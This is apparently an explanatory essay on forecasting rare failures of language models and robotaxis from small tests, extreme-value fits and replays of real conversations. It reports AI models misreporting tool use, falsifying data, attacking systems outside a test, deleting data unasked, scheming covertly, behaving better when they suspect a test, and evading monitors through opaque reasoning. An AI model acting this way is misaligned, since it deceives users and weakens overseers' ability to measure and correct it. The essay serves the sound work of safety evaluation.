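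Even if a company built up its fleet slowly, it needs to release each update in stages too, because the new version has almost no record of its own. If the company sends an update to 3,000 taxis overnight, they will drive 450,000 miles on it the next day. Updates can be frequent. By May 2025, OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year.

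## Can rare failures be forecast from a small sample?

A tester who records only whether each answer was acceptable learns little from 1,000 acceptable answers, as the zero-failure bound showed. But a language model's answers are partly random, so two queries that were both refused may have had very different chances of getting a dangerous answer. One might draw dangerous instructions once in 100 attempts, the other once in a trillion. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use such differences to forecast failures in deployments hundreds of times larger than the test in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. Most of the team worked at Anthropic.

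### Extending a line

The method starts from a query's *elicitation probability*, p, the chance that the model shows a given unwanted behaviour when it answers the query once. A tester can estimate p by sending the query many times and counting how often the behaviour appears, but this is slow when p is small. If the behaviour is one exact sentence, the tester can instead calculate p without sampling, by multiplying the probabilities the model assigns to each successive piece of the sentence.

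The tester then converts p to a score (all logarithms here are natural):

ψ = −log(−log p)

This formula keeps forecasts of p from exceeding 1. Suppose the top 1% of test queries have p of at least 0.001, and the top 0.1% have at least 0.01. If p kept growing tenfold with each tenfold step in rarity, it would reach 1 at one query in 100,000 and an impossible 10 at one in a million. The score has no upper limit, so the tester can add the same amount at each step (0.41 in this case), and p approaches 1 without passing it.

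| Share of queries at or above this level | Score ψ | Elicitation probability p |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (from the test) | −1.93 | 0.001 |
| 1 in 1,000 (from the test) | −1.53 | 0.01 |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | −1.12 | 0.05 |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | −0.72 | 0.13 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 (forecast) | −0.31 | 0.26 |

The forecast for the worst query in 100,000 is therefore about 0.13. This example uses two points, whereas Jones and colleagues use the ten highest scores in the test. If S is the share of queries that score above ψ, they fit the line

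log S = aψ + b

and extend it. One query in n should score above −(log n + b)/a, which the tester converts back to a probability.

Extreme-value theory gives a reason to expect a straight line. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many random numbers tends towards one of three standard distributions, much as their average tends towards a bell curve. For one of the three, the Gumbel distribution, each equal increase in score cuts the share of queries scoring higher by about the same factor, so plotting that share on a logarithmic scale against the score gives a roughly straight line.

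The theory does not determine which of the three shapes a particular model will follow. Jones and colleagues argue for the Gumbel shape partly by analogy with training, where a language model's prediction error falls along a similar line as computing power grows. Trying more queries is a little like training for longer, because both search for a higher probability. The analogy makes the line plausible, but the results of the forecasts are better evidence.

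### What the line can forecast

*Worst-query risk* is the highest p among the n queries, which is 0.13 in the example. It matters most to a developer who is worried about a single very effective *jailbreak*, a prompt that gets around a model's safety training.

*Behaviour frequency* is the share of queries whose p is above a chosen threshold. For a threshold of 0.5, the line in the example gives a behaviour frequency of about one in 47 million.

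*Aggregate risk* is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers every query once:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

The owner of a fleet usually cares most about the chance of at least one failure, which can be high even if no single query is very dangerous. In the example, 100,000 queries should include about 1,000 with a failure probability of at least 0.001, of which about 100 have a probability of at least 0.01. Those queries alone would produce at least 1.9 failures on average, so the chance of at least one failure is at least 85%, although the worst query fails only 13% of the time.

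### How accurate the forecasts were

The main experiment used 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. For each question, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 queries meant to draw out the answer. The researchers measured how likely a model was to reply with one fixed harmful sentence. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the *base* version of each, meaning the model before its training as an assistant.

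They made forecasts from test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and checked them on separate sets of 10,000 to 90,000, which stood in for deployment. As a baseline, they fitted a bell curve to all the test scores, which assumes that −log p has a log-normal distribution. The table gives errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was ten times too high or too low.

| Result | Line through the ten highest scores | Log-normal baseline |
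|---|---|---|
| Average error, worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Worst-query forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |
| Average error, behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Average error, aggregate risk (from 1,000 queries) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The line clearly beat the baseline, but its average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. The typical error in worst-query risk fell from a factor of about 100 with 100 queries to about 20 with 1,000. In a 100-query test, the ten highest scores are the top tenth of all scores, which is too large a share to count as a tail.

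Jones and colleagues' forecasts of worst-query risk came within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time across all these settings. (The baseline was too low 72% of the time, but the match is a coincidence.) For misuse forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, the forecasts came within a factor of ten 86% of the time, which is the better-known figure.

If the 72% and the average error of 1.7 describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by an average of at least 3.5 powers of ten, or a factor of about 3,000. Many of these misses probably involved very small probabilities, since the average error in p itself was below 0.02. But a developer with only one forecast would not know whether it was one of the bad ones.

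The errors leaned towards caution. The method's forecasts were too low only 34% of the time, and Jones and colleagues point out that an unbiased method's would be too low half the time. The lean is stronger than that comparison suggests, because even if a tester knew exactly what score one query in n exceeds, the highest score among n queries would exceed it 63% of the time.

A model can word the same dangerous instructions in many ways, so a fixed sentence represents them poorly. The researchers therefore ran a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampling 100 to 500 answers to each of 10,000 queries and checking them for a telltale keyword. The average error in worst-query risk was 0.17 powers of ten, but the probabilities in this experiment were much larger, which leaves less room for error on that scale. The forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query's risk would exceed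 50% three times out of four.

In another experiment, which involved no attackers, the researchers wrote 100,000 sets of system instructions for ordinary jobs such as sales or medical assistance. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. Developers most need a forecast when no instructions in the test have pushed that probability past 0.5, but the advantage was smaller in those cases, with errors of 0.14 and 0.18. A model's multiple-choice answers may also differ from what it does in a real job.

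### Why the line can miss

A single query can change the forecast considerably. In the worked example, the top 0.1% of a 1,000-query test is one query, with a p of 0.01, and the forecast for 100,000 queries is 0.13. If that p had been 0.005, the forecast would have been 0.04, and if it had been 0.02, the forecast would have been 0.29. Using ten points reduces this sensitivity but does not remove it, because ten is still a small number.

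*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) separates this noise from two other sources of error, one of which is curvature. Even a bell curve's tail bends slightly, although its maxima tend towards a Gumbel distribution, and the bend matters when the test is small.

The other is a rare kind of query that the test lacks. Suppose one query in 10,000 is of a kind the model handles badly. A 1,000-query test has a 90% chance of containing none, while a 90,000-query deployment is almost certain to contain some. The line then describes only the ordinary queries. If those carry no information about the rare kind, a better way of fitting the line won't help.

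This could explain part of the original method's success. Jones and colleagues had one model write all the queries about a given substance from one prompt, so the queries were probably more alike than those of real users. Schwarzer and Niekum instead used 85,601 real prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, and scored each by the chance that the reply would begin with an offensive word. They forecast from 44 prompts at a time. For all eleven models, the forecast was too low at some deployment sizes. At each model's worst deployment size, the highest real probability was between 5 and 246 times the forecast, and this ratio showed no consistent trend with model size.

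That is a harsh test, since the ten highest of 44 scores are nearly a quarter of the sample, and picking each model's worst size makes the errors look larger. The errors are also not far from the factor of 100 that Jones and colleagues had with 100 queries. Their direction is more worrying, because these forecasts would have falsely reassured developers.

With larger tests, the forecasts were often too high rather than too low. When Schwarzer and Niekum forecast from 5,000 prompts to 50,000, their forecasts of reply length and a toxicity rating were on average too high, apparently because both scores level off near a ceiling while the forecast line keeps rising. On one small model, forecasts of the offensive-word score for deployments ten times the size of the test were on average too low when made from 1,000 prompts and too high when made from 25,000. A developer therefore cannot multiply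 every forecast by a safety factor learned from a different behaviour or test size.

The proposed remedy is to train the model until its highest scores follow the line more closely. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error about 60-fold and also made leaks much rarer. On the toxic prompts, the first attempt broke the models, which mostly replied with asterisks. A gentler version cut the error by a factor of 3.2 and left the replies largely normal. The largest model trained this way had 8 billion parameters, so nobody knows yet whether the remedy would work on the biggest commercial systems.

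### Better estimates of p

*Importance sampling* makes it possible to estimate p from fewer answers. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) alter a model's internal activity so that it misbehaves more often, sample from the altered model, and correct for the change. If a harmful answer is 1,000 times as likely from the altered model as from the original, it counts as a thousandth of a failure. This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than repeatedly sampling the original model, and a tester can use it to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers. It requires access to the model's weights, which a developer has but an outside auditor may not.

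Angell and colleagues also show how much testing a single reply per request can miss. Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when the researchers took only its most likely reply to each. When they sampled 10,000 replies per request, the model gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

Innocent rewording can also make a harmful answer much more likely. For one request to the model Phi-4, the most effective of 25 paraphrases raised the chance from about one in a million to 19%. A test that includes only one wording of each request may therefore miss the wordings most likely to produce harmful answers.

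Angell and colleagues then used their estimates to predict worst-query risk on held-back queries, and the predictions were close. But the held-back set was only a little over twice the size of the test set, and a random split of paraphrases would put versions of the same request in both. The result is therefore better evidence for the estimates of p than for long-range forecasting.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate the probability of a rare event in steps, without access to the model's weights. For example, if a tenth of prompts produce long replies, a tenth of those produce very long ones, and a tenth of those produce extremely long ones, then one prompt in 1,000 produces an extremely long reply. A tester can measure each tenth with a modest sample. Eshra and colleagues estimated the chance of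 runaway replies with as few as 200 evaluations. But they drew the prompts from an artificial distribution built from another model's vocabulary, and they warn that their probabilities do not estimate how often the behaviour will occur in deployment.

All of these methods need someone to name the behaviour first and find a way to score it. Before the GPT-4o update, OpenAI had no release test that scored sycophancy, so it had no scores to extrapolate from. The methods also mostly score one reply at a time, whereas OpenAI's long-running model went wrong over a series of steps that each looked acceptable. Jones and colleagues also assume that test and deployment queries come from the same mix, and a change in that mix can make the forecast wrong.

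### Near misses on the road

A car company cannot send a taxi through the same moment of traffic 10,000 times to see how often it crashes. It could replay the moment in simulation with small variations, but the answer would depend on how the simulated pedestrians behave. Companies usually count near misses instead.

The 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study recorded two years of everyday driving in the United States. *An Open Case-based Reasoning Framework for Personalized On-board Driving Assistance* (2022) reports that the study contains 68 crashes and 760 near-crashes, or about 11 near-crashes per crash. The paper defines a near-crash as a conflict that requires a quick, severe manoeuvre to prevent a crash. If the same ratio held for a new fleet, a company that saw 22 near-crashes and no crashes in a test could estimate that it had driven far enough to expect two crashes.

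Extreme-value theory can also use how close each near miss came to failure. *Real-time risk estimation for active road safety* (2024) applies it to sensor data from Waymo's cars, estimating crash risk from the most dangerous moment in each block of data. The sensors' limited range may bias which near misses they detect.

These calculations are only as reliable as the link between near misses and crashes. Guo, Klauer and colleagues (2010) studied that link in the 100-Car data in *Task 3-Evaluating the Relationship Between Near-Crashes and Crashes*. The frequencies of contributing factors in crashes and near-crashes were strongly related, but pooling the two kinds of event consistently understated the risks. The ratio of near-crashes to crashes also depends on which events a researcher includes. *Crashes and crash‐surrogate events* used a sample with 38 near-crashes and 13 crashes, or about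 three to one, and modelled the ratio as varying with circumstances. Its predicted crash frequencies matched the observed ones reasonably well, but 13 crashes are too few to show much about rare ones.

In a much larger comparison, *From Lagging to Leading* (Li, Shahane and colleagues, 2026) matched hard braking recorded through Google's Android Auto with ten years of police-reported crashes in California and Virginia. Stretches of road with more hard braking had more crashes in both states, even after the researchers allowed for road type, ramps and number of lanes. Hard braking also appeared on 18 times as many stretches as crashes did.

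But the link was much stronger in Virginia than in California. The coefficient relating crashes to the logarithm of the hard-braking rate was 0.23 in Virginia and 0.02 in California. If the logarithm is natural, a road with twice as much hard braking had about 17% more crashes in Virginia and about 1% more in California. Hard braking can help a highway agency find dangerous junctions, but a company that used one state's coefficient to forecast crashes in the other could be badly wrong.

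Counts of evasive manoeuvres can miss near-crashes involving automated cars. Li and colleagues cite a principle from Guo's work that near-crashes can stand in for crashes only if the two have similar causes. A human driver who brakes hard has usually seen the danger late. The taxi that mistakes an open-doored tram for a parked lorry does not detect the danger at all, so it never brakes. The event goes uncounted unless a tram passenger dodges the taxi. The company would have to measure how close the car came to people, preferably with sensors or software that do not share the error.

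### Checking a forecast against a release

Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts on at most 500,000 queries, including reused ones. Neither they nor the follow-up studies compared a forecast made before a release with failures counted after it. That comparison would be the best test of whether the method works at the scale of a real fleet.

Before release, the developer would write down the behaviour, how it will be judged, and the number of failures it expects. If the forecast is one failure in ten million replies, a billion replies should contain about 100, give or take 20, so a forecast that was wrong by a factor of ten would be obvious. Grading the replies would be more difficult. A program that wrongly flags one reply in a million would raise 1,000 false alarms, so people would have to read everything it flagged. The developer would also need to plant some known failures to learn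 how many the program misses.

One accurate forecast would prove little, since the original method was usually within a factor of ten. The developer would need a few dozen forecasts for different behaviours and models, including some behaviours that never occurred in the test. A taxi company could check its forecasts in a similar way by using the near misses in its first million miles to predict collisions over the next ten million, then comparing the prediction with the actual number, provided that it didn't change the software during that time.

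## Can deployment conditions be reproduced before release?

OpenAI has compared forecasts with outcomes in this way, though for failures much more common than the ones Jones and colleagues had in mind. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) used a new model to replay real ChatGPT conversations, estimated how often it would misbehave, and checked the estimates after release. They call the method *deployment simulation*.

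A tester who writes prompts has to guess what users will ask and how often. A random sample of recent conversations contains each kind of request in roughly the proportion that users send it, so the tester doesn't have to estimate the weights in the earlier formula for a fleet's failure rate separately. The sample also gives a model fewer clues that it is being tested.

### How a replay works

Suppose someone asks GPT-5.2 to check a household budget and sends six messages in all. The researchers pick one of those messages at random, say the fourth, and delete everything after it. The new model then writes the next reply, using the same conversation GPT-5.2 had at that point, including GPT-5.2's earlier replies.

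An automated audit searches the new replies for unlisted kinds of misbehaviour. The researchers add anything important to their list and fix the instructions for grading each behaviour. Their forecast for each behaviour is the share of new replies that show it. After release, they run the same graders on the model's real replies.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations with the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, from August 2025 to March 2026. All came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and software removed identifying details first. Williams and colleagues excluded temporary chats, staff and enterprise accounts, conversations with attached files, and OpenAI's programming agent, Codex. They also left out the API, which other companies use to build products on the models. The main results therefore don't cover cases such as a user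 uploading a contract or a company connecting the model to its own database.

The study covered 20 behaviours. Eleven involve disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and most of the others are forms of dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished work. GPT-5 Thinking did the grading.

### Forecasts and outcomes

The table shows some results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies. The old rate is the one the researchers measured for its predecessor, GPT-5.2.

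| Behaviour | Old rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

*Calculator hacking* is when a model uses the browser tool as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched the web. The simulation predicted that this would nearly disappear, but it became three times as common. The predicted rate corresponds to about three cases in the roughly 200,000 replayed conversations, while the actual rate would have produced about 70, a difference far too large to be chance.

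The simulation predicted whether a behaviour would become more or less common better than OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", an existing test built from real requests that had drawn bad answers from earlier models. Williams and colleagues compared the two over three releases, in which 13 rates of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation got the direction right in 12 cases and the challenging prompts in seven.

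Three of the six wrong predictions from the challenging prompts involved extremism. No model gave an extremist answer to those prompts, so the test predicted no change. Without those three cases, the challenging prompts were right seven times out of ten and the other test nine times. Over all 27 comparisons, including small changes, the challenging prompts were right 16 times and the other test 20 times. OpenAI could not have known before a release which rates would change by a factor of 1.5, so the score of 12 out of 13 overstates how much a developer could trust a given forecast.

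Across all 20 behaviours and three releases, the forecasts and the actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where 1 would be a perfect straight line. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. These figures are less impressive than they sound, because some behaviours are a hundred times as common as others and usually stay that way. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for assuming that nothing would change, with a median error of a factor of about 1.5 for both.

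The researchers had registered a test of whether the simulation would score better than the old rates. It did so on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse. The table gives p-values at three stages of the analysis, each the chance that the simulation would do at least as well as it did if it had no real advantage.

| Version of the forecasts | Against the old rates | Against challenging prompts |
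|---|---|---|
| 6 March 2026, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| 20 April, after release but before anyone on the team saw the outcomes | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Final, after corrections | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The forecasts made before release did not clearly beat either alternative. In April, Williams and colleagues made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts, which did better. After seeing the outcomes, they corrected two mistakes that had favoured their method. One was a copying error that put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. They therefore say the final result against challenging prompts is not confirmatory.

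The simulation did not beat the old rates overall, but the result was close. The scoring rule gives most weight to common behaviours, and leaving out fabricated facts alone would put the simulation ahead. Its forecasts were also closer than the old rates to the actual rates for eight of the 11 behaviours that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only three of the other nine. This favours the method, because a developer mainly needs warning of large changes. But a large predicted change was not a reliable warning. For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted changes by a factor of at least 1.5 for eight behaviours, and three of those rates moved in the opposite direction.

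Williams and colleagues found that auditing simulated replies for unlisted misbehaviour would have revealed calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, before that model's release. This was the audit's one success, and calculator hacking was the only significant new kind of misbehaviour they knew of in ChatGPT over the period. It was also the most common misaligned behaviour in the study, so it was fairly easy to find.

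### Environment error and context error

A forecast can be wrong because the test software differs from the real service, or because people use the new model differently from the old one. The first is *environment error* and the second is *context error*. Williams and colleagues separated them by replaying GPT-5.4 on its own conversations once it was in use:

forecast / actual rate = (rate on old conversations / rate on new conversations) × (rate on new conversations / actual rate)

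The first bracket compares two rates from simulations of GPT-5.4 that differ only in the conversations used, so its ratio is the context error. The second bracket compares a simulated rate with a real one, using conversations from the same release, so its ratio is the environment error. If context error halves a forecast and environment error doubles it, the two cancel and the forecast is right by luck.

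The largest errors came mainly from differences between the test environment and deployment. If the environment had matched perfectly, no forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5. The calculator-hacking forecast was too low by a factor of 21, so the environment must account for at least a factor of eight. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from ChatGPT's, a problem they have since fixed. This difference would plausibly matter most for calculator hacking because it depends on a browser tool.

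A developer can check for environment error before release by replaying the old model on its own conversations and comparing the result with its known rates. OpenAI did this with the previous model, GPT-5.5, in its system card (the safety document published with a model) for GPT-5.6 Sol. The median error was a factor of 1.5, and several errors were too large to be chance, so the environment was still not fully realistic.

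Comparing simulations of the old and new models cancels part of this error. If the software halves the apparent rate of hateful content for both models, the ratio between them is still correct, and the developer can multiply the old model's real rate by that ratio to predict the new model's rate. For the nine kinds of disallowed content with published figures for GPT-5.4, this would have reduced the typical error from a factor of 1.48 to 1.39. Using the old model's real rates unchanged as the prediction gives a typical error of a factor of 1.65. Nine behaviours in one release are too few to be sure of the improvement, but the adjustment takes no extra work.

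Context error may have been small because people used GPT-5.4 for much the same things as GPT-5.2. Even so, the rate of the typical behaviour varied more while a single model was in service than between one release and the next. OpenAI's changes to the models' standing instructions explain some of this variation. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying only the most recent conversations instead of sampling from the whole period, as they did.

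### Simulated tools for agents

Replaying an *agent*, a model that acts through software tools, is harder. If the new model runs a command the old one did not, there is no record of what the computer would have returned. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the damage the test is supposed to predict.

Williams and colleagues took about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI staff had given to Codex when it ran on GPT-5.4, and replayed them with GPT-5.5 while another language model simulated the computer. A judge based on GPT-5.4 saw the real and simulated endings of a task and had to pick the real one. At first it picked the simulated ending only 11.6% of the time.

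The researchers then gave the simulator the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past commands and responses, and read-only access to network services. The simulated ending now fooled the judge 49.5% of the time, about the rate expected if the judge were guessing.

A simulated tool response can look real and still be wrong. Williams and colleagues note that unexpected tool failures often lead agents to misbehave. If the simulator produces too few of these failures, the forecast rate of misbehaviour could be too low even though each task looks normal. Comparing the simulated rate with the rate in real use is a better check. When the researchers replayed GPT-5.4 on its own tasks, the rates were close, and OpenAI describes them as "just about, within error bars".

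The original conversation also helps less when the new model takes a very different path from the old one, which is when a developer most needs the forecast. In simulations of two later models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the simulated ending fooled the judge about 42% of the time. By then the judge was GPT-5.6 Sol, so the drop from earlier simulations could mean that the simulation was less realistic or that the judge was better.

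### Public conversations for outside auditors

Only the developer has its users' recent conversations. To test whether outsiders could use the method, Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations that people had with older models in 2023 and 2024. The conversations came from WildChat, the public collection that Schwarzer and Niekum used for their toxic prompts.

The WildChat replays had an average error of a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. They correctly indicated the better of two models 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is weak evidence for choosing between two models, but an auditor could use the replays to tell roughly which failures are common and which are rare.

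In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) show that this version fails for six behaviours connected with agents, such as lying about tools. Errors for these were about 37 times as large as for the other behaviours. About two-thirds of the WildChat conversations had at most two user messages, so the data contain little of the long work that agents do.

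Outsiders also usually cannot read a model's private reasoning, which graders use to judge whether the model misled someone on purpose. In Sheahan and Carroll's analysis, hiding that reasoning from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviours from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. For concealed uncertainty, the error roughly tripled.

Sheahan and Carroll also replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts on 15 models from four companies and had an OpenAI model judge the answers. The resulting ranking of models closely matched one from Petri, Anthropic's automated tool for testing alignment, for the 11 models both covered. They warn that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. Both rankings may also reflect mainly common faults, such as poor refusals, rather than the dangerous behaviour Petri is designed to find.

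### Recognising a test

A realistic conversation gives a model less reason to suspect a test. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 read finished conversations, without the context of having written them, and classify each as real use or an evaluation. It classified 5.4% of real conversations as evaluations, compared with 5.1% of simulated ones and 99 to 100% of those from traditional evaluations.

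The traditional tests were recognisable by their exam-style questions or requests for a file called *solution.py*. The real conversations that GPT-5.2 mistook for tests mostly came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. Some similarity between the 5.4% and 5.1% figures was to be expected, because the real and simulated conversations had the same kinds of user message and replies from the same model.

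The researchers also searched GPT-5.2's reasoning for remarks about being in an alignment test. These appeared in 0.018% of real conversations and in 1.2% to 26.8% of two groups of alignment tests. *Metagaming*, meaning any reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor the model, appeared in 0.12% of real conversations and in over 60% of both groups. On every measure, the rate in simulated conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real ones.

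The match was less close for a newer model doing agent tasks. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of simulated Codex tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks and 0.76% in the original traffic. Several models produced the original traffic, so comparing it with Astra's simulated tasks doesn't isolate the effect of the simulation. Either Astra shows this awareness more often in general, or it detected something about the simulated tools that the older models missed.

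### Behaving differently because of it

A model may recognise a test and behave as it always does. What matters is the difference between its failure rate when it suspects a test, a, and its rate when it does not, b. If it suspects a test in a share s of cases, the measured rate is:

sa + (1 − s)b

Suppose a model deceives users in 1% of the conversations it takes for real use, but in only 0.1% of those it takes for tests. A traditional evaluation that it recognises 99% of the time would give a deception rate of about 0.11%. In real use, where it suspects a test 5.4% of the time, the rate would be about 0.95%, nearly nine times as high. If the model deceived users equally often in both kinds of conversation, recognising the test would make no difference to the measured rate.

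To measure the gap, researchers have to change what the model believes while keeping the task the same. Anthropic did something close to this in 2025 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had shown no misbehaviour in some alignment tests. When researchers weakened an internal signal linked to recognising tests, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. Altering a model's internal activity can have other effects, so 8% is not a forecast for real use, but it is good evidence that the original score was misleading. OpenAI accepts that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced alignment results, and cites Sonnet 4.5 and its own o3 as examples.

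Training can make the problem harder to see. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, trained o3 to reason about rules against scheming. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% across their tests. OpenAI cautioned that its models may also have become better at recognising tests, which would exaggerate the improvement.

Apollo faced the same difficulty with Astra in 2026. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But at the highest reasoning setting, about half of Apollo's samples included remarks by Astra that it might be in a test. Because of these remarks, and because it had only three days for testing, Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence either way.

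Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult simulated hacking exercises in which it seemed to have internet access by accident. Astra attacked software projects outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, but in only two of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. Astra often considered that the setting might be simulated, so it may have attacked only because it thought nothing was real. The institute doesn't know how much this influenced Astra. It notes that in earlier real incidents, models from other companies acted outside their permitted limits after wrongly deciding that parts of their surroundings were simulated.

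These results support replaying real conversations, but they don't establish that a model behaves the same way in a replay as in use. Matching the rate at which GPT-5.2 suspects a test is only indirect evidence of this, whereas matching how often it misbehaves would be direct evidence. Environment error measures how far the simulation falls short of matching the misbehaviour rate.

### Forecasts for later releases

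OpenAI has continued to publish simulation results. In the GPT-5.5 system card, OpenAI estimated that severe misbehaviour in its own staff's coding tasks would occur in about 0.01% of cases, the same as for GPT-5.4. By the time of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI said its simulation software had changed too much to fairly check the GPT-5.5 forecasts for ChatGPT against what had happened. OpenAI could avoid this problem by keeping the old software running for one more release.

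For GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT, OpenAI predicted about 30% fewer false claims of completed work and 10% less concealed uncertainty than with GPT-5.5. For coding tasks inside the company, it predicted more severe misbehaviour, defined as actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. OpenAI then monitored the model's internal use and found increases "of similar magnitude". The simulation was useful here because it correctly predicted worse behaviour, but the system card gives no further detail about the match, so readers cannot calculate the size of the error.

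The forecast for Astra was more favourable. Over 54,218 replayed coding tasks, OpenAI's monitor flagged severe misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the flags are independent, sampling error alone means the true reduction could be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. When OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model had mentioned a possible test, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags. The reduction therefore doesn't seem to depend on tasks where Astra wrote down its suspicions, but Astra may have suspected other tests without mentioning them in its reasoning.

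### What a replay can miss

A replay can reveal only behaviour that occurs in the sampled conversations. OpenAI says its experiments could not measure behaviours rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. To estimate lower rates, a developer would have to deliberately oversample riskier conversations and correct for the oversampling, or extrapolate from the tail of the distribution, as Jones and colleagues did.

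Replaying past conversations can't test how a chatbot will use a new ability, because the relevant conversations don't exist yet. If a company gives a chatbot access to users' bank accounts, last month's conversations will contain no requests to move money. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) proposes searching users' responses after release for signs of unforeseen failures.

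The simulation also stops after one reply. In early experiments with ChatGPT, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns. But flattery that builds up over weeks, or an agent's slow drift from its instructions, might not show in any one reply.

Grading errors can stay hidden because the same grader produces both the forecast and the outcome. If it misses half of harassment cases, a forecast of 30 per 100,000 will match a measured rate of 30 while the true rate is 60. The grader can also flag errors that aren't there. OpenAI warned that its GPT-5.5 figures for fabricated facts might include false alarms caused by the software that removes personal details.

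The graders for coding agents are good at finding the kinds of misbehaviour that have been described to them. OpenAI's monitor gave a severe rating 97.6% of the time on 21 real transcripts that people had labelled severe. When the researchers removed the description of the relevant category, to imitate a new kind of misbehaviour, the monitor rated fewer than half of severe cases as severe. It still rated 95% as at least moderately serious, but OpenAI's staff mainly reviewed cases in the top two levels.

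Many of these judgements also depend on models reasoning openly. When asked to write their reasoning in an unusual way, such as alternating capital and small letters, GPT-5.6 Sol complied 16% of the time in reasoning of about 1,000 tokens (word fragments), and Astra 61%. A drop in detected dishonesty from Sol to Astra could therefore partly reflect reasoning that reveals less, though this result doesn't show that Astra hides its intentions in normal use.

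OpenAI designed the method, ran it, graded the results and holds the data. Its researchers published their predictions in advance and reported corrections that weakened their own case, which makes the study more credible than most company evaluations. But nobody outside the company can repeat the main comparison, and OpenAI's choice of which conversations to exclude affects both the forecast and the outcome.

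### What would settle the question

The most useful next step would be for an outside auditor to check the developer's forecasts against a release. The developer would hand over its forecasts, software and grading instructions beforehand, and the auditor would compare the forecasts with the old rates and with other tests. The traffic should include attached files, business customers and agents.

The number of releases needed to show that the simulation beats the old rate depends on how often it does. If the simulation is closer for 70% of behaviours, two releases with 20 behaviours each would probably be enough. If the true figure is 55%, as it was for GPT-5.4, it would take about 30 releases, even if every behaviour counts as an independent test. An advantage that small might not justify relying on the method for a release decision.

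At least one of the releases should give the model a major new ability, since GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were so similar that the old rates were good forecasts. If context error stayed below a factor of two or three after such a change, developers could trust replays much more widely.

The auditor could measure the effect of evaluation awareness by giving a model pairs of tasks that are identical except that one contains a clue that it is a test, such as a file named *solution.py*. If the model misbehaves equally often with and without the clue, its ability to recognise tests has little effect on that behaviour. If it misbehaves less often with the clue, the difference is a rough estimate of how much traditional tests understate the risk.

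## What robotaxi fleets revealed after they were fielded

Much of the record on driverless taxis after their release is public. In the United States, a company that finds a safety defect in its vehicles must report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. The reports describe what the cars did, when the company noticed and what it changed. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, has filed several. By November 2026 it ran driverless rides in 15 metropolitan areas, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026).

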